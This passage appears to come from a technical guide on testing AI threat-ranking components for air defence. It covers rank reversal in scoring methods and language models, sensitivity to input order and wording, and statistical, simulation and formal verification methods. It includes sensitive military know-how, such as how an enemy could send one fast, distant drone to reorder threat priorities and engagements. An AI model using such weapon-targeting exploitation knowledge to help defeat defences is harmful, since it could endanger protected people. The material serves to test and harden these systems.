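Without D, the speeds cover a range of 100 m/s. A is 50 m/s faster than B, which is half the range and adds 0.25 to A's score relative to B's. B is 5 km closer, which is a fifth of the distance range and adds 0.10 to B's score relative to A's, so A leads by 0.15. When D arrives, the speed range grows to 600 m/s and A's score advantage from speed shrinks to 0.04. B's advantage from distance is still 0.10, so B moves ahead.

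A and B have not changed. The formula is fixed and deterministic, and involves no learning. Any aircraft at D's distance would reverse the order of A and B if it flew faster than 450 m/s.

Officers could defend either order. If both aircraft flew straight at the asset, B would arrive after 60 seconds and A after 67. An order that depends on D is much harder to defend. With two launchers and threat-by-threat assignment, the system would engage A and B before D appeared, and B and D afterwards. An enemy could exploit this by sending one fast, distant drone.

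### Rank reversal in AHP and TOPSIS

Decision researchers call this a rank reversal, meaning that two options swap places because the other options changed. It violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines IIA for a model that gives each option a probability. Under that definition, the ratio between the probabilities of A and B must not depend on what else is in the list. A threat ranking only needs A and B to keep their order, which is a weaker condition. If D had flown at 350 m/s, A's lead would have shrunk from 0.15 to 0.07 without a swap, so testers should record the margin as well as the order.

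Two common methods for combining criteria can produce rank reversals. One is the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which converts people's comparisons of pairs into weights and scores. In its usual form, the options' scores on each criterion add up to 1. Belton and Gear showed in 1983 that adding a copy of an existing option could change which option came first.

An invented example with three aircraft and two equally weighted criteria shows how. X scores 0.1 for closeness and 0.7 for weapons, Y scores 0.8 and 0.1, and Z scores 0.1 and 0.2. Y ranks first with an average of 0.45, ahead of X with 0.40. Then a second aircraft identical to Y arrives. AHP divides each score by the total for that criterion, which is now 1.8 for closeness and 1.1 for weapons. X now ranks first with 0.35, while Y and its twin get 0.27 each. Y falls behind X because the twin raises the closeness total, which reduces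 Y's main score, much more than the weapons total, which reduces X's.

The other method, TOPSIS, defines an ideal option with the best value on every criterion and a worst option with the poorest. It scores each option by how close it is to the ideal compared with the worst. If TOPSIS uses the same rescaling as the table above, A scores 0.86 and B 0.69 without D. With D, they score 0.49 and 0.52.

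These methods are used in threat ranking. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), for example, follows the usual TOPSIS steps to rank threats by criteria such as range, velocity, altitude, lethality and intent.

*TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) reviews earlier work that traced reversals in TOPSIS to the rescaling and the choice of ideal and worst points, both of which depend on the set of options. Changing only one of these steps may not be enough to prevent reversals. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024) describes R-TOPSIS, a version in which the user fixes the range of each criterion in advance and the ideal and worst points also stay fixed. *Towards Explainable TOPSIS* (2023) concludes that well-chosen minimum and maximum values prevent reversals.

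Somebody still has to choose those values, and the choice can change the order. With ranges of 0 to 1,000 m/s and 0 to 50 km, the simple weighted sum puts B ahead of A by 0.475 to 0.45, whether or not D is present. With 0 to 800 m/s and 0 to 100 km, A leads by 0.59 to 0.58. A wider range makes each unit of a criterion count for less, so choosing the range is a way of choosing the weight. But the designer makes that choice once and openly, and it doesn't change when another aircraft appears.

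### The same effect in a learned model

A person can find the cause of these reversals by reading the formula, but in a neural network the same dependence may be spread over thousands of parameters.

A network that takes one track's data at a time can't compare tracks, though the software that prepares its inputs may still rescale them using data from the whole scene. Networks that take the whole scene often use attention, a calculation that mixes information from other tracks into each track's data. For each track, the network calculates how relevant every other track is, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tracks' data.

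In a much simplified example, each track's data are a single number: 0.71 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.20 for a newcomer, D. The network gives D a weight of 10 per cent when it processes A and 2 per cent when it processes B, and the rest of the weight goes to the track itself. A becomes 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.66, and B becomes 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.68. A and B swap places because D resembles A more than it resembles B in some way the network learned. A real network repeats this over many layers with hundreds of numbers per track.

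Many models end by normalising their scores across the list into probabilities that add up to 1. This step doesn't change the order of the existing tracks, because an extra track lowers all their probabilities by the same factor. The lower probabilities do matter if the system raises an alarm above a fixed level, because a new track could push A below that level.

Rajput and colleagues measured the effect in Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev sorted short messages, such as questions from bank customers, by topic. They first offered it only the right answer and its strongest rival, then added a third option. Because Jev's output varies from run to run, they ran every list twice and subtracted the effect of that variation.

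Every type of added option changed the odds between the original two. On the banking questions, an option from an unrelated subject received about 0.1 per cent of the probability, yet in 5.6 per cent of cases the top choice changed in at least one of the list orders tried. When a call was repeated with no added option, the top choice changed in 1 per cent of cases. Where the original two were close, it changed in about 15 per cent of cases with an added option. The distortion grew each time the number of options doubled, up to the maximum of 255.

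A small firm ran the study on one version of one text model and used a language model instead of a person to check the added options. But the firm fixed its plan before the main measurements, and its method separates the added option's effect from noise, which a simple before-and-after comparison would not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. It tested six principles of consistent choice on a range of language models, and the models followed IIA least consistently. The odds between two options shifted even when the third was worse than one of them in every respect.

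### When the other tracks should matter

Scoring each track alone would stop irrelevant tracks from changing the order of two others, but it would also miss cases where tracks are relevant to each other. Two fighters flying a kilometre apart on the same course are probably making an organised attack, and each may be more dangerous than it would be alone. A slow aircraft may matter more if it is jamming the radar for a bomber behind it. In the example above, AHP did worse than ignore other tracks, because it lowered Y's score when a twin arrived.

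Scoring options separately can also reduce accuracy. When Rajput and colleagues asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, the dependence on other options almost disappeared, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. In text ranking, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) report in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* that scoring documents together helped with questions whose answers draw on several documents, but not with judging whether a passage is relevant to a search.

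A designer can keep useful context and still make it testable by making it a named input for each track, such as the number of unidentified aircraft within 5 km on a similar course. A wingman then raises A's score for a reason that anyone can check, while an airliner 80 km away has no effect. On balance, named inputs seem the safer choice, although they only cover relationships that somebody thought of. A network that takes the whole scene might learn others, but then the tester has to work out whether a given swap reflects a real tactical pattern or an accident of training.

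Before testing, the developer should write down which relationships may affect a score. Without that list, a developer can explain away any swap afterwards as "context".

### Language models and the order of the list

Ten tracks in a scene have no natural order, but a language model's prompt has to list them one after another. In most language models, the calculation for each word uses only the words before it. The model can therefore use the first track when it processes the second, but not the reverse.

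In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested how much input order affects the way language models rank films and books for recommendation. They gave three models lists of 15, 25 or 50 items and shuffled each list into 20 orders. They took the rankings from the models' internal probabilities, so the same prompt always gave the same ranking and any difference came from the shuffle.

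They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. For lists of 25, the average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70. On average, the rankings from two shuffles of the same list therefore disagreed on 15 to 21 per cent of pairs, or about 45 to 63 of the 300.

Accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. For every model, one correction method put a relevant item in the top five most often, but its tau was below 0.13. The most consistent method, with a tau of 0.76 to 0.83, picked the best item, removed it, reshuffled the rest and repeated. It needed 25 model runs for a list of 25 items.

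Frohmann and colleagues found a similar gap between quality and consistency. Five scorers had almost equal ranking quality, but each kept different documents above a threshold when the input order changed. The overlap between the sets a scorer kept ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 across the five scorers.

A ranker can also systematically favour items in certain positions in the list. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved the relevant passage through all 20 positions in a list and found that existing rankers did worse when it came late. One cause was the training data, in which relevant passages usually came near the top. Training on varied orders and giving more weight to rare positions made performance much steadier, though the resulting ranker did slightly worse than some rivals when the relevant passage was in the first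 few places. *ResRank* (2026) reports that reversing the input order lowered its ranker's quality score by over six points on average, but adds that search engines usually supply a list that is already roughly in order. Tracks listed by time of detection would not have that advantage.

In the largest comparison, *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that choose from a list of options. They counted an answer as reliable only if it was right in every order tried. By this standard, the models lost between 13.5 and 64.2 per cent of their average accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions. One commercial model kept 97.8 per cent of its accuracy with four options but only 44.2 per cent with 151. Part of that fall comes from the method, because the researchers tried as many orders as there were options, which gave the model 151 chances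 to fail instead of four.

Liu and colleagues also compared remedies on their own model, which lost 10.4 points of accuracy by the same standard. Averaging over eight random orders reduced the loss to 3.5 points but took eight times the computation. They removed the loss completely by changing the attention so that the model processed each option with the question but without the other options. Average accuracy did not fall when they trained the model this way, but it fell by 1.1 points when they applied the change to a model already trained.

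That remedy doesn't guarantee independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last step still uses all the options to score each one, so adding an option could change the odds between two existing ones, even though shuffling them could not. A component can therefore pass a shuffle test and fail an added-track test.

A claim that a model scores options separately also needs checking. Rajput and colleagues say a small model called Kev-4B does this, and its odds hardly moved when they added an option. But Liu and colleagues found that the same model gave different answers for about 18 per cent of pairs of orderings. The two teams may have run it differently.

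### Wording, and language models in military settings

Rewording, like shuffling, presents the same facts differently. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five language models a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked what the president should do. They measured how much two answers differed in meaning on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 usually means unrelated. Replacing words with synonyms gave a score of about 0.08, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as real differences.

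With the usual random word choice, 20 answers to the same prompt differed by more than that on average for all five models. The team then turned off the randomness for the four OpenAI models and wrote 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The answers differed less, but still more than expected for answers that meant the same thing. For three of the four models, rewording the prompt had about as much effect as a little random word choice. Changing the countries or the model's role had a larger effect, though that may partly reflect real differences between the crises.

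These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date. The measurement was also indirect, because it is hard to judge whether two paragraphs recommend the same policy. Later ranking experiments, such as Bito and colleagues', avoid this problem by comparing scores or positions. They show that even models that produce exact, repeatable numbers still depended on how the input was presented.

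In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center used a language model to assign weapons. They objected that standard assignment methods add up separate scores for each interceptor and target pair, which ignores how simultaneous engagements affect each other. Their system wrote the distances, closing speeds, threat levels and asset priorities into a prompt for GPT-4o mini, which returned a list of targets for the interceptors. Other software checked the format of the list, prompted the model again if it was wrong, and switched to a conventional optimiser if errors continued.

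In one simulated scene, ten interceptors defending three assets stopped all ten targets within 290 seconds. Conventional methods did about as well. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe the assignments as consistent and write that the prompt's format ensures deterministic behaviour. A strict format makes an answer easy for software to process, but it doesn't determine which target each interceptor gets. Autenrieb and Ostermann report no tests with shuffled targets, reworded prompts or repeated runs.

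The prompt also contained the previous assignment and told the model to keep it unless a change was clearly better. Since a conventional optimiser could supply the first assignment and the targets flew without manoeuvring, a model that copied the old list might have looked just as consistent. In the paper's sample answer, the list is identical to the previous one, although the accompanying explanation mentions two reassigned interceptors. The experiment shows that such a system can be built and can complete an easy scene, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the order of the targets in the prompt affects which ones are assigned interceptors.

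### Running the tests

The tester starts each run from the same saved state, with learning off. The tester adds new tracks after the track filter because adding raw radar returns could change A's and B's position estimates. Before comparing the lists, the tester confirms that the data for the original tracks are unchanged.

1. **Add one harmless track**, such as an airliner flying away at 80 km. Repeat with tracks that are unusually fast, slow, high or distant, since extreme values stretch a scene's range the most. Increasing the new track's speed in steps will show where A and B swap, as they did at 450 m/s in the example.
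2. **Remove each track in turn.** Ten tracks need only ten runs, each of which leaves 36 pairs to compare, and the tester doesn't have to invent any aircraft.
3. Replace one track with another. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a version of this test for language models, which compares A and B in the lists ABC and ABD and keeps A and B in the same places so that position can't explain a change.
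4. Add a copy of an existing track, which would expose the fault in AHP.
5. **Shuffle the list.** Ten tracks have 3,628,800 possible orders, but Liu and colleagues' method needs only ten, arranged so that each track appears once in every position. The tester can add random orders afterwards, because ten chosen orders may miss the worst one.
6. If the component uses a language model, reword the prompt with random word choice turned off. Twenty versions would match Shrivastava and colleagues' test. They should include changes that an engineer might make without much thought, such as writing metres instead of kilometres or renaming "Track A" as "Track 7".

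After each run, the tester deletes any added track from the list and calculates the swap rate among the rest. If an added track D enters in first place and pushes A to second and B to third, A and B have not swapped. The tester should also note whether a different original track now leads. Adding a track changes the batch size, which can change the last bits of the scores, so if two nearly equal tracks swap, the tester should repeat the run with a blank track in D's place. If they still swap, the cause is the arithmetic and not D.

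A swap after shuffling or faithful rewording is always a fault, because the scene is the same. Always listing the tracks in the same order, such as by track number, would hide the fault without fixing it, since a track could still rank higher because of its number. A swap after adding or removing a track is a fault unless the developer's list of permitted relationships explains it. The tester should also check those relationships by adding a wingman beside A and confirming that A's score rises.

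## Work out how many tests would be needed

The tests described so far start from scenes that the tester chose. To claim anything about the remaining scenes, the tester must either try them all or have a reason to think the tested scenes represent them. A short calculation shows that trying them all is impossible.

### Counting the scenes

Suppose the tester describes each track by distance, speed, altitude, heading and type, and allows ten levels for each. Ten tracks then have 50 variables, which makes 10^50 combinations. A computer running a million tests a second would need 10^44 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Many combinations are the same scene with the tracks listed in a different order, but removing these duplicates still leaves over 10^43.

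The number of tests depends heavily on the component's design. If it scores each track alone, the ranking follows from ten separate scores, and the tester has to try only the 10^5 possible inputs for one track. Trying them all takes a tenth of a second, which is another good reason to avoid scoring each track against the whole scene.

Ten levels are coarse, though. On a scale up to 1,000 metres per second, speeds would be tested about 100 metres per second apart. Under the heading rule, a course change of two degrees was enough to swap tracks A and B. With 1,000 levels for each variable, one track has 10^15 possible inputs, which would take 32 years to test. Taşdemir and Atan's network has 26 inputs, so ten levels each give 10^26 combinations per track. Testing them all at the same rate would take about 230 times the age of the universe.

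### Why ordinary software is easier to cover

Nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a million a second would take over 580,000 years. Engineers still rely on such programs, so the number of inputs can't be the only objection to learned scorers.

Testers can manage without trying every input because the code and its specification divide the inputs into groups. For example, a rule might add 0.1 to the score of any aircraft flying faster than 300 metres per second. Speeds up to 300 follow one branch of the code, and higher speeds follow the other. A tester who tries one speed from each group and a few close to 300 has good grounds to expect the same behaviour at the other speeds in each group. If the specification gives the threshold as 250, a test at 275 will expose the mistake.

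A learned scorer has no such grouping. A small neural network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so one scene can run every line of its code, and code coverage can reach 100 per cent after a single test. Some networks contain units that switch on and off, which divides the inputs into regions. But training puts the boundaries wherever they reduce the error, and no document states how the score should behave in each region.

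In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that learned components are difficult to test because their specification is implicit in the training data and the training objective, so the tester has nothing explicit to check the behaviour against. They also point out that no practical dataset can cover every event in a physical environment.

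They make a similar point about rule engines, which combine many hand-written rules without a written description of the overall behaviour. Written and learned scorers therefore differ only in degree. A five-term weighted sum has no branches either, but anyone can see from the weights that a higher speed score always raises the total, and by how much, so a few tests can stand for many.

### Cover every combination of a few factors

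Combinatorial testing gives up on covering every scene and instead covers every combination of a few factors at a time. With two levels each for speed, identification reply and type, there are eight possible aircraft. Four tests are enough to include every pair of levels:

| Speed | Identification reply | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Yes | Bomber |
| Fast | No | Airliner |
| Slow | Yes | Airliner |
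| Slow | No | Bomber |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. To cover every combination of levels for any *t* factors with *v* levels each, the tester needs at least *v*^*t* tests, because each set of *t* factors has that many combinations and one test can include only one of them. For the ten-track scene, with ten levels per factor, the minimum is 100 tests for pairs, 1,000 for triples and a million for sets of six. Real test sets are larger because some combinations are repeated, but they still need far fewer than 10^50 tests.

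The four tests in the table leave out a fast bomber that does not reply, the aircraft an officer would worry about most. They would miss a fault that occurs only when all three of those conditions are present.

There is evidence that such faults are uncommon in conventional software. In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Most failures needed only one or two factors, and none needed more than six.

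There is good reason to doubt that this holds for learned components. A conventional fault often depends on a few conditions in the code, whereas a learned scorer combines all its inputs, so many small changes can add up. In Taşdemir and Atan's weighted sum, changing any two criteria by 0.02 shifts the total by at most 0.0053, but changing all 26 shifts it by 0.02. Tests that cover every pair may include such a combination by chance, but they aren't guaranteed to.

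Combinatorial testing is still worthwhile for inputs that change in jumps, such as type, missing replies and blank readings. Much of the software around the network is conventional, and the NIST evidence applies directly to that part.

### Groups of scenes or random draws

Developers of self-driving cars face the same choice. They can divide traffic scenes into groups and test some from each, or drive and test the car in whatever scenes occur. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using a model from the 1990s in which the software has one fault and testers remove it completely if they find it.

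Suppose a tester divides air scenes into 100 groups, has time for 1,000 tests, and runs ten in each group. The fault affects one group only, where it appears in a tenth of the scenes. The ten tests there find it with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If the tester instead draws all 1,000 scenes at random from normal use, the chance of finding it depends on how common the group is:

| Affected group's share of normal use | Found by ten tests per group | Found by 1,000 random tests |
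|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 65% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.996% |

Grouping does better than random testing when the fault lies in a rare kind of scene, and worse when the scene is common. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. The number of faults found is a poor measure of either method. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing dozens of those faults improves reliability less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

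In normal use, a threat-ranking component mostly processes airliners and friendly aircraft, and attacks belong to the rare groups. A tester therefore needs grouped tests for attacks, whatever the random tests find. But even complete coverage of the groups doesn't give a failure rate. The groups also have no natural boundaries, so somebody has to decide what speed counts as "fast".

### Three million tests for one in a million

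Statistical testing estimates a failure rate. The tester draws scenes at random from the kinds the component will encounter, runs them, and counts failures. Officers must be able to agree on what counts as a failure, such as leaving an approaching bomber out of the top three.

The 3/*p* rule for repeats also applies to different scenes. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails on fewer than one scene in a million therefore takes about three million independent scenes without a failure. If one scene fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

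The tester also has to decide what counts as one scene. A five-minute raid with a new ranking every second contains 300 rankings, but they are nearly identical, so it is safer to count the raid as one test. If a simulator runs a raid in three seconds, three million raids take 104 days on one computer, or about a day on a hundred. That is practical, but it is much harder to find three million realistic, independent raids and judge whether the ranking was right in each.

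The records need to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a car's safety monitor that can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. They find that a log that counts failures without recording their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A ranking component can fail in the same two ways, by putting an airliner first or ranking a bomber too low, with very different consequences.

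Their paper raises another problem with records from real use. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Likewise, if the system engages the first track on the list, nobody sees what that aircraft would have done next. Someone has to infer it from data recorded before the engagement, and the inference may be wrong.

### Where statistical testing runs out

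Aviation authorities and engineers sometimes ask for failure rates as low as 10^-9 an hour. By the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating such a rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no method could avoid such numbers. Their example was a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, which should run for about 10^10 hours before its first failure. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

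They then examined two supposed shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and fix faults. In an earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years (the match with the figure above is a coincidence).

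The other was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three threat scorers trained on the same data would probably also fail on the same inputs, since none of them would have learned from an aircraft missing from that data.

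Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes 16 days. A threat-ranking component updates every few seconds, so it falls well outside the exception if every update counts as an input. If the requirement applies to each raid instead, and raids are rare, the number of tests may be manageable. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in every case.

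### What happened with self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Measuring their death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release.

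At the time, Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. By June 2026, their successors at Waymo had driven 271.3 million without a human driver. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, or about three crashes instead of 58. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS, an American insurers' institute, checked Waymo's record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles.

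Derek Jones, a software engineer, called Kalra and Paddock's 400-year figure "just silly" on a mailing list in December 2025, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerned the decision to release a vehicle. A large fleet can show afterwards that it was safe, but by then the public has already taken the risk. Strigini seems right, and the distinction matters even more for weapons, because an air-defence system may go years without a real attack, while cars build up miles every day.

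Waymo's record also shows how little a run without failures can prove. The company had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles of driving in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

### Evidence from before the test

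The 3/*p* rule does not use what was known about a component before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) re-examines the figure of 275 million miles using Bayesian inference, which uses test results to update an earlier degree of belief.

Suppose the developer has good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. The remaining 10 per cent of the probability could cover any level of safety, so Zhao and colleagues assume the worst case for the claim, which here is a car only just less safe than a human driver, because that would be the hardest unsafe car to detect.

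The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so the odds have to rise by a factor of about 2.1. The worst-case car would get through 69 million miles without a death 47 per cent of the time, and the safer car almost always would. The safer car is therefore about 2.1 times as likely to do so, which makes 69 million miles enough. If the developer starts out only 10 per cent sure, the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

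The same arithmetic for a ranking failure rate of one in a million gives about 755,000 tests for the confident developer and 5.2 million for the doubtful one, compared with three million under the simple rule. The reduction comes entirely from the developer's earlier confidence, which must be based on evidence rather than general optimism about the network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence might come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned parts, that engineers can check by conventional methods.

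A new version weakens the evidence from the old one. Suppose the old car has driven its 69 million miles. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further driving. If the developer is 99 per cent sure of that, it needs another 19 million miles, and if only 80 per cent sure, 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the developer began with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met its design target, whereas confidence in the new version is only relative to the old one. Retraining can change rankings even on the same data, so 80 per cent may be a fair estimate for a retrained scorer whose developer has not compared the two versions.

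### When the tests don't resemble use

All these calculations assume that each kind of scene is as common in testing as in use. The overall failure rate is the average of the component's failure rates in each kind of scene, weighted by how common that kind is. So the same component can have very different overall failure rates in places with different mixes of scenes.

For example, a component might fail in one routine scene out of 10,000 and in one massed raid out of ten. If raids make up 0.1 per cent of the test scenes, its overall failure rate in testing is 0.02 per cent. In a war where half the scenes are raids, the same component would fail in 5 per cent of scenes, 250 times the test rate. Waymo's results have a similar limit, because Quartz (2026) reports that its cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

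Testers can allow for ordinary changes in use by reporting a separate failure rate for each kind of scene, so that a commander can combine the rates in whatever proportions seem likely. Reporting the rates separately also makes it clear where there is little evidence. If 0.1 per cent of three million test scenes are raids, the system has been tested on only 3,000 raids. Even if it passed all of them, the tester could claim only that its failure rate in raids is below one in 1,000.

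An enemy is a worse problem for testing than weather or traffic because the enemy may look for the component's weak points. If one attack in a million defeats the ranking and the enemy finds out which, every later attack can use it. A failure rate averaged over random scenes then predicts almost nothing, and the tester has to ask whether the enemy could fly any attack that the component would rank wrongly.

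### Search for failures in a simulator

Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures automatically. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision. The search is adaptive because it learns from earlier runs, and the component under test can stay frozen.

For a threat-ranking component, it would work like this:

1. The tester defines a failure, for example a bomber staying outside the top three for ten seconds.
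2. The tester lists what can vary at each moment, such as turns, sensor errors and lost replies, and gives each a probability.
3. A search program chooses these variations and the simulator plays the scene.
4. The program scores the run. A failure earns a large reward, and a near miss earns more than a comfortable pass. Unlikely variations cost points.
5. The program uses the scores to choose better variations, and repeats the process thousands of times.

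The penalty in step 4 keeps the search from finding only implausible failures. If sensor errors follow a normal distribution, three errors of one standard deviation each are about 60,000 times more likely than one error of five standard deviations with the other two at zero. The search therefore favours the three smaller errors if they also cause a failure. When testing for deliberate attacks, it makes sense to keep the penalty for sensor errors but remove it for the aircraft's manoeuvres, because an enemy can choose an unusual course as easily as a common one.

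The result is a recording of a specific failure, which an engineer can replay and study. The method doesn't estimate how often failures happen, and a search that finds none may have covered the wrong cases or stopped too early.

### Make rare failures common, then correct for it

To estimate the failure rate with importance sampling, the tester makes rare events much more frequent in the simulator, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

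Suppose the component misranks a bomber only when two particular identification replies are both missing. If each goes missing independently on one look in 1,000, the true failure rate is one in a million. In the simulator, the tester raises each reply's chance of going missing to one half, so a quarter of the runs fail. Each failure was (0.5/0.001)², or 250,000, times more likely in the simulator than in reality, so it counts as 1/250,000 of a failure. In 1,000 runs, about 250 will fail, and the estimated failure rate is 250/250,000 divided by 1,000, which is one in a million.

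The standard error of this estimate is about 5.5 per cent. Ordinary random testing would need some 330 million runs for the same precision.

The example is unusually favourable because the tester already knew what caused the failure. If the component also fails when a radar reports late, and the tester didn't make late reports more common, 1,000 runs will probably miss that failure and the estimate will be too low, with no sign of the error. It is sensible to use a search to find the causes first, then importance sampling to estimate their frequency.

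The weights also depend on the assumed probabilities. If replies actually go missing on three looks in 1,000, the failure rate is nine times as high. If an enemy jams both replies at once, the losses are no longer independent, and the failure rate could be as high as the rate of jamming. Salako and Muhammad note that researchers have used importance sampling to test complete driving systems, but that such methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed information.

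### From the simulator to real sensors

Both the search and the sampling test the component only in the simulator. Simulated radar data is often too clean, with tidy random errors and few of the false echoes, gaps and swapped identities found in real tracks. A learned scorer may also react to small details of the data that engineers didn't think worth simulating.

Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper uses invented figures to show how to check a simulator against reality. A car has 17 near misses in 500 scenes on the road, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenes, a rate of 2.25 per cent. The developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. The calculation gives only 83 per cent confidence, so the simulator fails the check.

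Running 4,000 simulated scenes raises the figure to 91 per cent, partly because the simulated rate in the example also moves closer to the real one. More runs alone would have helped little, because about 86 per cent of the variance came from having only 500 road scenes. The developer then improves the simulator, gets 58 near misses in 2,000 scenes, and passes. A final 50,000 simulated scenes give a near-miss rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98.

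That interval is far too narrow for the failure rate on the road. It accounts only for random error in the simulated runs, but the check allowed the simulated rate to differ from the real one by two percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from below 1 to nearly 5 per cent. A tolerance of two points is also far too large to support a claim of one failure in a million. Zhao and colleagues accept that the method does not work for rare failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none, and a poor simulator that also produces none will appear to match it. They add that similar failure rates in simulation and on the road can come from quite different failures.

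The tester can make a more detailed comparison by flying a few aircraft on known courses, recording the real sensor data, and simulating the same flights. The threat-ranking component should give nearly the same scores and margins for both, and tracks should drop out about as often and for about as long. If A and B swap ranks on 8 per cent of real looks but only 0.2 per cent of simulated ones, the simulated noise is probably too small, and a failure rate from that simulator will probably be too low. Friendly aircraft can imitate an attacker's course and speed, but they can't show how an enemy's jamming or decoys will look on the radar, so the simulator's accuracy remains least certain for the scenes that matter most.

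## Prove properties over whole regions of input

A simulator or flight test shows what the component does with one input. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including untested ones.

The proof works on ranges instead of single values. If a scorer computes 0.5*x* + 0.2 and *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. That takes two lines of arithmetic and covers infinitely many values of *x*. A hand-written weighted sum is nearly as easy. For example, with Taşdemir and Atan's weighted sum, errors of up to 0.01 in every input can't reverse the order of two tracks whose scores differ by more than 0.02. A neural network takes more work because its response to one input depends on the others.

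### The ranking property

Let **x** be the recorded inputs for tracks A and B, scaled from 0 to 1, and let ε be the largest error the tester wants to allow in any one input. The property is

score of A at **x**′ − score of B at **x**′ > 0, for every **x**′ whose inputs all lie within ε of those in **x**.

With ten tracks, proving that A stays first takes nine such properties, one for each rival. Proving that the whole order holds also takes nine, one for each pair of neighbours in the list. Proving that the same three tracks stay in the top three, in any order, takes 21.

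If the component scores each track alone, the verifier can find A's lowest possible score and B's highest separately. If the component scores tracks against the whole scene, or if one misaligned radar shifts both tracks together, the verifier has to analyze A and B together, which is harder.

A verifier can report that a property holds, that it is false (usually with a counterexample, an input that breaks it), or that the result is unknown. A sound verifier never reports that a false property holds. A complete verifier proves every true property if it has enough time.

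### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest sound method is interval bound propagation, which pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. Take an invented scorer with two inputs, closeness *c* and speed *s*, and two hidden neurons:

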